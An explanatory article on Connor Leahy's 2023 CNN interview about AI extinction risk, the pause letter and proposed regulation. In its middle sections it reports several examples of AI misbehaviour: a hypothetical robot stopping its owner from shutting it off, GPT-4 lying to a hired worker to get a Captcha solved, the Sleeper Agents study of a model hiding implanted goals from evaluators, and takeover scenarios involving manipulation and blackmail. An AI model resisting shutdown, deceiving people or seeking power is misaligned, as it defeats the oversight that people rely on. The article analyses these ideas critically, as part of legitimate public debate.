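# Connor Leahy's 2023 CNN interview with Christiane Amanpour on the risk of human extinction from AI

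## The broadcast of 2 May 2023 and the weeks before it

On 2 May 2023 the television journalist Christiane Amanpour interviewed Connor Leahy, then head of the London AI company Conjecture, in the London studio about the dangers of artificial intelligence. A day earlier Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists whose work underlies modern AI, had confirmed that he had left Google to speak freely about those dangers. Amanpour quoted Hinton's remark that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could lead to the end of the human race, and asked Leahy whether he believed it. "Not only is it not inconceivable, I think it is quite likely unfortunately," Leahy replied, according to the PBS transcript (2023).

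Public alarm about AI had been growing since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. By the day of the interview, the Associated Press article *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) described sounding the alarm as a popular pastime, with Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old Henry Kissinger among those taking part. It added that people inside AI research were drawing the most attention. Leahy was one of these insiders, though far less famous than Hinton.

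### The programme and its running order

The programme airs as "Amanpour" on CNN International and as "Amanpour and Company" on American public television. PBS and the New York station WNET launched the public television version with CNN in September 2018, according to the episode page from PBS (2023). The edition of 2 May ran for just under 56 minutes. KCET (2023), a public station in California, lists the same episode for 23 August 2023, evidently as a repeat. Leahy later returned for a special on AI.

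Amanpour began with Hinton's departure and a short BBC clip in which Hinton asked how to limit the risk of "things more intelligent than us taking control". She reported that Samsung had that day banned its staff from using tools like ChatGPT, citing security, and that IBM would pause hiring for roles that AI could fill, which put nearly 8,000 jobs at risk over five years. Then she turned to Leahy. (The transcript has her asking him about the "extension" of the human race. That is a slip for "extinction", the word in the captions and in her own introduction.)

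Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, spoke next from Stanford University, where she was international policy director of the Cyber Policy Center. She talked about the European Union's draft AI law, the inaction of the US Congress and fake political videos. During the segment, Amanpour played a clip of the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who had told CNN that morning that criminals would use AI and that some regulation was probably necessary. Amanpour ended the discussion with a remark by Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb, about going ahead with anything "technically sweet". Hinton had told the *New York Times* that he used to paraphrase the same remark when people asked how he could work on something dangerous.

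The cellist Yo-Yo Ma was there to talk about performing in national parks. Amanpour first asked him whether the threat of AI came up in his work too, and Ma said that the talk of eroding trust had fascinated him. At the end of his segment he returned to AI unprompted, and compared his hope for discoveries that serve people to the "CERN model" from the Leahy interview. CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of governments runs jointly. The rest of the hour was not about AI. Walter Isaacson interviewed Ben Smith about the closure of BuzzFeed News, and Amanpour paid tribute to the singer Gordon Lightfoot, who had just died.

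Leahy and Amanpour covered these subjects, in this order:

1. Hinton's worries, and whether AI could end the human race.
2. What the danger is: companies that are trying to build "god-like" intelligence.
3. The open letter of March 2023 and the pause its signatories wanted.
4. How AI differs from software that a programmer writes line by line.
5. Why the makers of these systems do not understand them, with bacteria and billions of knobs as comparisons.
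6. Whether AI could bring peace or end world hunger.
7. What AI is good for now, and the jobs it may replace.
8. The money and people going into more powerful AI, against the fewer than 200 people who, by Leahy's guess, worked full time on alignment.
9. Whether the genie can go back into the bottle, and Leahy's wish to see the AI labs testify under oath.
10. A joint laboratory on the pattern of CERN, and the lack of rules for private companies.
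11. Why the call for a pause went nowhere, and how soon the danger might arrive.

Leahy and Amanpour explained little of their vocabulary on air. Leahy's "god-like" AI is what researchers usually call superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in every field. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower threshold, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Leahy used the abbreviation once without spelling it out. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system do what its makers intend, especially when the system is more capable than they are. Amanpour called this "moral alignment", which sounds like teaching a machine right from wrong. Leahy accepted her wording but explained it as controlling something very powerful, and he counted alignment as one part of a somewhat larger field of AI safety.

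### Connor Leahy and Conjecture

Leahy came to these questions by building language models, the kind of AI that produces text. In 2019, as a student, he partially replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 from a dormitory room while OpenAI was still withholding the full model. In July 2020 he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. The Open Source Initiative, in *When hackers take on AI*, describes it as a grassroots collective of researchers who work to open up AI research. EleutherAI gave away a large collection of training text, the Pile, and a series of models. One of them, GPT-J, was in June 2021 the largest freely available model built in the style of OpenAI's GPT-3. Leahy told Amanpour that nobody could stop people from releasing cutting-edge AI on the internet, but neither of them mentioned that he had spent two years releasing capable models there himself.

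He started Conjecture with Black and Gabriel Alfour. In its announcement of 8 April 2022, Conjecture (2022) said it aimed to scale up alignment research and had chosen to be a for-profit company with products on the market so that it could scale investment quickly. Its backers included the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman; Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed later that year. Venture capitalists put in about $10 million. The founders kept full control of the board and a supermajority of the votes.

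Part of Conjecture's research was interpretability, the attempt to work out what the numbers and signals inside a network mean. The company also had its own safety proposal, "CoEm", short for cognitive emulation, which was to build AI that reasons in the ways people do and stays within limits its makers can state in advance. Leahy discussed CoEm that June on the podcast Clearer Thinking, in *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). Viewers of the CNN interview heard nothing about Conjecture's work. Amanpour asked twice what the company was doing, each time together with a question about regulation, and Leahy answered only the question about regulation. He had a business interest in the field he was describing as short of money. This does not make his description wrong, but viewers could fairly have expected to hear about it.

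In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's page *Connor Leahy* lists him as its US executive director.

### The pause letter

Amanpour asked about *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and Musk was among its backers. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and asked all AI labs to immediately halt the "training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had announced GPT-4, its newest model, only two weeks before the letter became news.

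The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every important developer. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would draw up shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. Work on smaller systems could continue, and existing products could stay on the market.

The letter does not specify how to measure whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4". In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute suggested limiting the amount of computation in a training run, which it said most researchers consider a good proxy for a system's power. The institute also conceded that the wider reforms it wanted would take longer than six months.

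Leahy described the request to Amanpour fairly, and added that he personally wanted a longer halt. Neither of them mentioned that he had signed.

When the letter became news on 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories and listed Leahy alongside Musk, Wozniak and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. Two days later the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. The first lists included some people who never signed, because someone had shared the letter on social media early and pranksters had added names. The institute then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top. Amanpour's "more than 1,000 or nearly 2,000" on 2 May was still well below the institute's count from a month earlier. The count on the letter's page has since reached 31,810.

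The letter does not use the word "extinction". After questions about propaganda and lost jobs, it asks whether to develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Leahy was blunter in a statement to Fox News around 1 April, saying that "the risk is human extinction" and that the developers of the models had said so themselves. He cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had described the worst case that year as "lights out for all of us" and had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Leahy also told Fox News that only a handful of companies were racing to build "God-like systems", so a pause would not affect most of the industry.

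Much of what Amanpour's viewers heard had therefore been in print a month earlier. The probability was new on 2 May. Leahy had told Fox News that the risk was extinction, but not how likely he thought it was.

### Hinton's departure and the phrase "not inconceivable"

Hinton had worked since 1972 on neural networks, mathematical models that loosely imitate the brain and that now run ChatGPT and its rivals. In 2013 Google paid $44 million for the company he had started with two students. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. On 1 May 2023 he confirmed that he had left Google the week before. According to *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), he told the *New York Times* that he regretted his life's work, could not see how to keep "bad actors" from misusing it, and feared that ordinary people would no longer be able to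 tell what was true. He also wrote on Twitter that he had not left to criticise Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

Hinton's alarm about machines taking over was recent. CNN reported that in a 2021 speech he had called that prospect "a very long way off" and said that autonomous weapons frightened him much more. He now told the *New York Times* that he no longer believed machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. Leahy was right when he said on air that Hinton used to think the danger was decades off and had changed his mind. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton gave the BBC one reason for the change, which was that many copies of a digital system can learn separately and instantly share what each has learned, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them found out.

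The phrase that Amanpour quoted comes from an earlier interview with Brook Silva-Braga of CBS, who spoke to Hinton in Toronto on 1 March 2023, according to a notice reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation (2023). CBS (2023) gives the air date as 25 March. When they spoke, Hinton was still at Google and the pause letter was not yet public. The forum post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* contains the full exchange. Silva-Braga asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity and told Hinton that he could laugh the question off. Hinton laughed and put the chance somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", then said, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." He went on to worry about a political system in which everybody has to be sensible, just after saying that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons right away if he had them.

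The post concluded that Hinton seemed more afraid of people misusing AI than of its makers losing control of it, and that he might or might not put the chance of extinction above 1%. That reading was fair in March. By 2 May Hinton was speaking more directly about loss of control. He told CNN's Jake Tapper that people should worry about how to stop "these things getting control over us", as Korn reported in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*. But he still had not called extinction likely. When Leahy said "quite likely" and named Hinton as someone else who was saying so, he was making a stronger claim than Hinton had made.

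Amanpour also told Leahy that she thought Hinton "may have been one of" the people who signed the pause letter. Leahy did not correct her; his "Yes" answered her next question, whether he remembered the letter. Prakash had reported the day before that Hinton did not sign, and Hinton confirmed it to Tapper on CNN on the day of the broadcast. He explained that if people in America stopped, people in China would not. The Future of Life Institute had answered that objection in March, arguing that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Hinton shared some of the letter's purpose. He told the *New York Times* that companies should not scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them. But he did not think anyone could stop the progress, and he told Tapper that he had no solution to offer instead.

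## The argument that superintelligent AI would end badly

Leahy never laid out his case in order on the programme. He made it in pieces, in answer to questions that were often about something else. Assembled from the PBS transcript, it has four premises:

1. The leading AI companies are trying to build "god-like intelligence", and they state this aim in their founding documents.
2. Engineers grow AI systems instead of writing them, and "we have no idea how these programs work internally".
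3. Tens of thousands of people work on making AI more powerful, while the number working full-time on alignment is "probably less than 200 people".
4. If people create a system "vastly more intelligent than the human race", then "I don't expect that to end well".

Extinction comes in only with premise 4, and even there Leahy left a gap, because plenty of bad endings leave people alive.

### "God-like" intelligence and the founding documents

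When Amanpour asked what "god-like" meant, Leahy described something that "outstrips humans in every form of capability", including physical tasks. OpenAI's founding documents describe less capable systems. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it aimed to "advance digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, and expected that AI would in the extreme case match human performance on virtually every intellectual task. The OpenAI charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Neither document contains "god-like" or "superintelligence". According to Conjecture's *AGI in sight* (2023), the mission of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was to "solve intelligence" by developing AGI, which is more ambitious but still short of the god-like AI Leahy described.

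So Leahy misdescribed the documents. He was closer to the truth about OpenAI's ambition, and the company has since become more open about it. In a September 2024 post, Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away (quoted in Nerlich, 2024, *Superintelligence*). *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) treats superintelligence as something a few companies might soon control and argues for spreading it more widely.

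The phrase "God-like AI" is often associated with Ian Hogarth, an AI start-up investor who used it in his *Financial Times* essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Hogarth thought that "a three-letter acronym doesn't capture the enormity" of AGI. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) recommended the essay on 14 April. But Leahy had already spoken of "God-like systems" to Fox News around the start of that month, so he need not have taken the term from the essay. The essay still has much in common with the broadcast. Hogarth also wrote that developers "grow" AI, wanted lab leaders to testify under oath, cited a 2011 warning by DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and held up CERN as a model. Amanpour brought up CERN on air, along with a graph from "some of the reading I've done" that showed spending on capability rising further above spending on safety. She may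 well have had Hogarth's essay in mind.

Hogarth applied "God-like" to AGI, while Leahy's definition of the term fits superintelligence. A viewer who heard only "God-like" could not tell that a company might reach AGI, as OpenAI defines it, and still be well short of what Leahy feared.

### Growing a program

Leahy's account of how AI differs from ordinary software was the most informative part of the interview. Engineers do write code for a neural network, but the code only sets out the network's structure and a procedure for adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. To train a language model, a computer feeds it a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next word. The lower the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, the larger the error. Calculus then gives a slope for each weight, meaning how fast the error would rise if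 that weight increased slightly. The computer moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. No one writes down a rule for answering a question at any stage.

Leahy compared this to breeding bacteria for better milk. The breeder keeps and breeds the bacteria that do well, without knowing what all their genes do. The comparison is right on the main point, that selecting for a result doesn't reveal how the organism produces it or what else the organism will do. But Leahy's further claim that engineers "just try an incredible number of programs" and look for the best is misleading. They mostly adjust one network, calculating at every step which way to change each weight, whereas a breeder has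 to wait for a useful mutation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, also uses the evolutionary comparison, but MIRI's *The Problem* concedes that deep learning is "much less random than natural selection".

His other comparison was a box with billions of knobs, which a supercomputer "twiddles" until it finds a setting that works. This is closer to the mathematics, although "twiddles" suggests random adjustment. Unlike a knob, which usually has one function, a weight works only in combination with many others. Researchers can also look inside the box, read or change any number and watch what happens, but they have difficulty working out what the numbers mean.

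OpenAI had already explained in its 2015 announcement that engineers design architectures that "twist themselves into a wide range of algorithms" depending on the data. Leahy went further, claiming that nobody understands the result "at all". When Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, challenged him on "no idea" that June, Leahy admitted that it was "a bit of an exaggeration" and offered "basically no idea" instead. He said he could not explain why a model had given a particular answer or repair the thought behind it.

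Interpretability researchers have mostly backed the weaker version. MIRI credits their field with "nonzero real progress", but quotes two of them saying in June 2024 that it had far to go. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who co-founded EleutherAI with Leahy, thought it "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Neel Nanda, who led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it "absolutely ridiculous" to treat progress as a sign that the field had the problem under control. In April 2026 Altman still expected AI's emergent behaviours to become "increasingly difficult to predict" as the technology advanced.

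Leahy also went straight from "we don't understand" to "we do not know how to control these things". These are separate claims, since people can control things they understand poorly, such as horses. They are connected here because developers who can't read a system's goals have to infer them from its behaviour, and a capable enough system could behave well only while someone is watching. MIRI doubts that better tools for reading goals would be enough, because the machinery that makes a system dangerous also makes it useful, so there is no separate "badness" circuit to find and remove.

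### How many people work on alignment

Leahy's figure of 200 alignment researchers was a guess, but it is consistent with the one count Hogarth provided. The 2021 *State of AI* report, which Hogarth co-wrote, found fewer than 100 across the main AGI labs. Leahy's estimate came two years later and covered the whole world, including universities and nonprofits. Alignment researchers made up about 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff, 7 per cent of OpenAI's and 42 per cent of Anthropic's, a much younger company in which Hogarth held shares.

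Any such number depends heavily on who is counted. Hogarth's example of alignment work was training GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, and he called most progress of that kind "cosmetic". Including everyone who does such work makes the field look far larger, but adds no one working on how to control superintelligence, which was the problem Leahy meant. OpenAI set up a team for that problem in July 2023, two months after the broadcast, and acknowledged that its existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence. It disbanded the team ten months later. According to MIRI, the team's leader, Jan Leike, said the company had severely under-resourced it.

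Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of effort. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls alignment "itself a hard research problem" and says the company expects its researchers to need AI systems that test ideas and find mistakes alongside them. If that works, 200 people could do the work of many more. But the people improving capabilities have the same help, so the imbalance Leahy complained of could persist.

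### The answer to "How?"

Early in the interview, after Leahy called extinction quite likely, Amanpour asked him to explain "in layman's terms" how it would happen. He replied that Google, OpenAI and others were trying to build god-like intelligence. When she asked what that meant, he defined it and said he did not expect it to end well. His answer did not explain how building such intelligence would lead to extinction.

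Leahy's warning on CNN also left out the condition that the system be misaligned. He warned about a vastly more intelligent system "of any kind", which would make a safe superintelligence impossible by definition. Leahy doesn't believe that, since a few minutes later he described alignment as the question of how to make superintelligence "go well". He put the warning better in 2025 on the podcast The Great Simplification, where he described the danger as systems more intelligent than people that are "not wise, kind, often called aligned with humanity".

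The full argument has at least three steps between great intelligence and disaster: the system pursues goals, those goals are wrong, and the system is powerful enough to achieve them. Leahy covered all three with Greenberg seven weeks after the broadcast.

Leahy's standard illustration of how a goal can make an AI dangerous is a robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible. It crashes through a wall on the way to the kitchen, and its owner reaches for the off switch. The robot stops the owner because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off, even though it has no fear of death. Resources and freedom from interference likewise help with almost any goal, so Leahy expects very different systems to seek them. He thought AutoGPT, a program that runs GPT-4 in a loop, already gave people the means to build such systems. GPT-4 breaks a goal into smaller tasks and issues a command, such as a web search.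 AutoGPT carries out the command and returns the result, and GPT-4 chooses the next step. The program's default goal was to make as much money as possible. When Leahy instead asked it for an impressive piece of science, it settled on cancer research and began looking up compounds.

MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plan whenever an opponent interferes but keeps playing to win. Companies want AI that can finish long projects, so they will build AI that persists in the same way.

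The argument gives good reason to expect the coffee robot to be persistent, but not to expect it to do absolutely anything for the coffee. Greenberg pointed out that people who want money are not usually willing to end life on Earth for it. Leahy answered that people are lazy and stop when they have enough, and that AI would be more like speedrunners, hobbyists who spend years trying to finish a video game a few seconds faster. "They are systems that are optimized for optimizing things," he said. But a training procedure that relentlessly reduces an error does not necessarily produce a system that pursues something in the world the same way, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

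There is a little evidence on each side of that line. MIRI points to o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that plans further ahead than earlier language models and "acts more tenaciously". This is the persistence MIRI predicted, but nothing worse. A test that OpenAI ran on GPT-4 before its release comes closer to the coffee robot. According to Hogarth, the model had to get a worker on a hiring site to solve a Captcha, the visual puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. GPT-4 lied to complete a task, but people had given it that task, and lying to one worker falls far short of fighting an owner who tries to switch it off.

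Leahy worried that a very intelligent machine could have the wrong goals. He agreed that it would know nobody wants a wall knocked down for coffee, but thought it might not care. He said ChatGPT could already explain what its makers intended, but would disregard those intentions when a user typed in the right trick prompt.

MIRI says developers have to choose a goal that is safe to pursue to the limit and then get that goal into the system, which it considers harder. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and they ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, which helped them survive and reproduce until they invented junk food. MIRI expects AI to acquire similar stand-ins for what its developers wanted, and expects these to diverge from the developers' goals as the system grows more capable.

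It is much less clear how far an AI's goals would differ from the ones its developers intended. Developers can at least try to find an unwanted goal and retrain the system, whereas natural selection had no way to inspect early humans and correct their sweet tooth. MIRI replies that a system may learn to hide its goals, and cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024. An AI that had received secret instructions in training kept them secret during evaluations, and made (incompetent) calculations about when to lie to its evaluators. This is evidence that testing can miss a hidden goal, but not that ordinary training creates one, because the researchers had put this one there.

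**Power.** Greenberg pressed Leahy hardest on this step. Leahy asked him to imagine a thousand copies of the mathematician John von Neumann who never slept, had no mercy, thought ten times as fast as a person and had orders to make as much money as possible. They might blackmail competitors or steal all the Bitcoin. Greenberg said that there was "still a big gap between that and the end of the world", but then suggested how it could be bridged. He said a thousand von Neumanns could probably make a billion dollars and could probably use it to make 100,000 more von Neumanns, who could probably build a drone army.

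Chains like this feel stronger than they are. If an outcome requires five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of the whole chain is about 33 per cent. Leahy's defence is that he isn't relying on any one chain, just as he can predict that a chess champion would beat him without predicting the champion's moves. MIRI likewise says that a superintelligence could prepare many attempts at once and would need only one to work.

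The chess comparison holds only if better thinking decides outcomes in the world as it does in chess. But people start with nearly all the resources, and experiments take time. MIRI acknowledges the second point. It imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, and so do nearly two centuries of thinking each week. It accepts that their technology would not advance 10,000 times as fast, just as a car 100 times faster would not get the shopping done 100 times faster. MIRI still expects the scientists to win, as a modern army would against a medieval one.

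The argument also has to show that losing control of AI would lead to human extinction. Leahy's example was an AI that builds giant obelisks, digging up mountains for stone and clearing away the people who object, much as builders of a dam flood an ant colony without hating ants. MIRI adds that people might build a rival AI, which would give the first one a reason to remove them, and that waste heat from runaway industry could make the planet uninhabitable within months. These are reasons to think an indifferent superintelligence would be deadly if it took over completely and kept expanding, but they are much weaker reasons to think that a system with partial control or modest aims would kill everyone.

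### Objections in the studio and in print

Marietje Schaake, who followed Leahy on the May programme, objected to the word "god-like". These capabilities do not "fall from the heavens above", she said. People seek them, design them, improve them and test them "day in and day out". Her objection was about responsibility, and she took the extinction warnings seriously enough to call it "preposterous" that companies continued to run such a risk. Her point is compatible with premise 2, since people can choose the aim, the data and the release date of a system whose workings they do not understand. But she was right that religious language makes a business decision sound like fate. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, goes further in an essay for *Noema* magazine, calling superintelligence a "quasi-political forecast" from people who gain power by making it seem inevitable. Slashdot's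 *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* summarises his case. His argument is a fair reason to distrust the companies' forecasts, though it has less force against Leahy, who wanted the companies to stop.

Leahy met more direct resistance on Amanpour's July panel (PBS, 2023). Nina Schick, an AI adviser who wrote a book on deepfakes, wanted to separate the "hypothetical scenario" of AI taking over from the reality that "we decide". Leahy said he fully agreed that people had a choice, but he expected AI to take over by default if they did not use it. He then compared humans with chimpanzees. A couple of million years ago, he said, their common ancestor split into two lines, and one developed a brain roughly three times as large. (The actual split was several million years earlier.) That line went to the moon and built nuclear weapons, and the other is now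 "at the complete mercy" of it.

The chimpanzee comparison answers Schick quite well, because chimpanzees never got to decide anything. It is weaker as an argument about extinction, since chimpanzees still exist. Leahy had given a more complicated account of it in January, in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023). There he said that brain size supplied only the hardware, and that "the difference is, is that humans have memes", meaning ideas that pass from one person to another. He said that people with fully modern skeletons made little besides hand axes for some 70,000 years, until their culture suddenly began to develop quickly. If so, raw intelligence was not enough to give humans control of the planet. That ought to reassure anyone who imagines a lone machine gaining power through intelligence alone, but it is less reassuring about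 language models, which start with most of what humans have written.

Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science, said later on the same panel that generative AI could appear amazing but was "actually very dumb", just "predictive text". Leahy did not reply. He could have said that his premise was about future systems, so the failings of the 2023 ones did not count against it. Those systems were also improving fast. Hogarth had reported that April that GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10 per cent on the bar exam and GPT-4 in the top 10 per cent, and o1 later planned further ahead than either. These improvements do not prove that the models understand anything. But Schick, who largely agreed with Hall, said that whether they understood was "neither here nor there", because they could transform the labour market anyway. The same reply works for premise 4, which depends on what a system can do rather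 than on whether it understands.

Near the end of the panel, Leahy explained how he expected superintelligent AI to cause harm. He predicted "very charming manipulation" and clever negotiation rather than "evil terminators pouring out of a factory". The systems would make their companies billions, he said, until the chief executive was no longer needed.

A better objection than any of these came from a commenter on the forum version of *The Problem*, who argued that MIRI's case "effectively leans on very fast takeoff speeds", meaning a quick jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The commenter would have been less critical of a more modest conclusion, that AI is extremely dangerous and survival uncertain. Speed matters because MIRI says developers must solve many problems on the first critical try. If there are instead several years with AI systems of about human ability, researchers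 can watch them fail, learn from the failures and use the systems to work on alignment. MIRI answers that an unaligned assistant is a poor choice for that job, and that a system with no real chance to seize power reveals little about what it would do with one. These difficulties are serious and make success uncertain, but they don't show that failure is nearly certain. Leahy told Greenberg that he did not know whether takeoff would be fast or slow, only that it would not last more than a few years.

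The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thinks that both sides spend too long on whether a "rogue" AI would escape control. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer and how it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. On this view, even a perfectly obedient system could lead to catastrophe in the wrong hands, so rejecting Leahy's account of wrong goals is not enough to refute premise 4.

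### "Quite likely" beside other estimates

People who have studied the question disagree widely about the odds. Hinton has said he would tell governments there was a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, but in April 2024 he put the existential threat at "more than 50%". Leike put the probability between 10 and 90 per cent in August 2023, while he was still leading OpenAI's superintelligence team. MIRI's leaders, whose paper collects these figures, put it above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, is at the other end of the range. According to Hogarth, he mocked the pause letter and called people with such worries "doomers".

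These numbers are hard to compare because only some have a deadline or a condition. They also come mostly from people known for worrying about the subject, so they don't show what the average AI researcher believes. When Leahy said "quite likely" in May, he gave no number, date or condition. His statement is stronger than Hinton's 10 per cent and roughly in line with the "more than 50%" that Hinton gave almost a year after the broadcast.

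## The remedies proposed on air and what became of them

Leahy's remedies, like his argument, were scattered through the interview. Amanpour herself brought up the pause and a joint laboratory modeled on CERN. Leahy added that lawmakers should question the AI companies under oath, and complained that no rules governed what those companies were building. These proposals would require different things of governments and have fared very differently since, though viewers could easily have taken them for one plan.

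### A pause

The March letter called for a six-month pause in training, but Leahy told Amanpour, "I personally push for longer." He did not say how much longer, or what would have to happen before training could resume. Six months might be enough to agree on some safety tests, but hardly anyone thought it was enough to solve alignment. Sam Altman criticized the letter on this point two weeks later, when he told a Senate subcommittee that he was not sure what the labs should do once the six months were over. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but this was OpenAI's existing schedule rather than a concession to the letter.

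The call for a pause was only five weeks old when Amanpour asked why it "went nowhere", but she was right. On 10 May Google announced that it was already training Gemini, its next large model.

Leahy's explanation was that "a lot of people are just not informed". He said people in the field often suppose that nothing can be done and that nobody cares, but he thought people did care. Ignorance may explain why the public did not press for a pause, but not why the companies carried on. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who were already well informed. They blamed "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and a lack of tools for slowing down together. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In 2023, for example, Elon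 Musk signed the pause letter in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

Nobody could have enforced a pause. The letter's fallback was a government moratorium, but no American agency had clear power to stop a training run, and Congress rarely creates such a power within six months.

A pause would also have been hard to verify. Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might check a limit on training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a paper from the same month as the letter. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) The specialised chips used for training would occasionally save a record of the model's weights. The developer would log the whole run, and inspectors would check the chips' records against that log. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could build up a hidden stockpile. None of these checks were in place in 2023, so a company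 that paused would have had to trust its rivals to do the same. Competition and the lack of verification probably explain the failure to pause better than public ignorance does, though an informed public might have pushed governments to deal with both.

The employees who signed the 2026 letter asked for less than a pause. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, and did not say that anyone should slow down yet. According to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July. Some of the press took it for a second attempt at a pause. CNN's report, which ABC7 Los Angeles (2026) carried, was headlined *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The employees' concern also differed from that of the 2023 letter, which was about systems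 more powerful than GPT-4. They were worried about AI that automates AI research.

One signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, soon went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. But in the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

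Amodei wants a law instead. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what it would contain:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
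- A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help to improve its successors.
- Some further rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, noted that Anthropic has begun to apply the waiting period to itself, but for 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law. The company has also postponed training its next model from November to January. The 2023 signatories wanted frontier companies to hold back training for safety's sake, but they wanted every company to do so for at least six months, whereas Anthropic has done it alone for about six weeks.

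In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objected to Amodei's company proposing to slow the race when it was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei at least agrees that companies should not police themselves, since "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger everyone.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much closer to what Leahy wanted. Congress has not passed it. According to the magazine *Reason*, which opposes the bill, it would pause advanced AI development, outlaw superintelligence and systems that show certain "precursor" traits, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The 2023 letter, by contrast, asked for a temporary halt and left superintelligence for later.

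### Testimony under oath

Leahy's own first step was more modest: he wanted Parliament and Congress to make the labs say under oath how risky they thought their work was and what could be done about it. He said the public deserved to know because heads of the labs had spoken openly of extinction risks, "some of them as far back as 2011".

Leahy was probably thinking of Shane Legg. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, a year after co-founding DeepMind, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Asked about the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI, he answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The interview supports Leahy's date, but Legg was only one person, and he was DeepMind's chief scientist, not its head. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist in 2011.

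Leahy got a version of his hearing two weeks after the broadcast, when Altman testified on 16 May 2023 before a Senate subcommittee that customarily swears in its witnesses. On *First Move with Julia Chatterley* (2023) that morning, CNN correspondent Donie O'Sullivan predicted a "pretty surface level" hearing and thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

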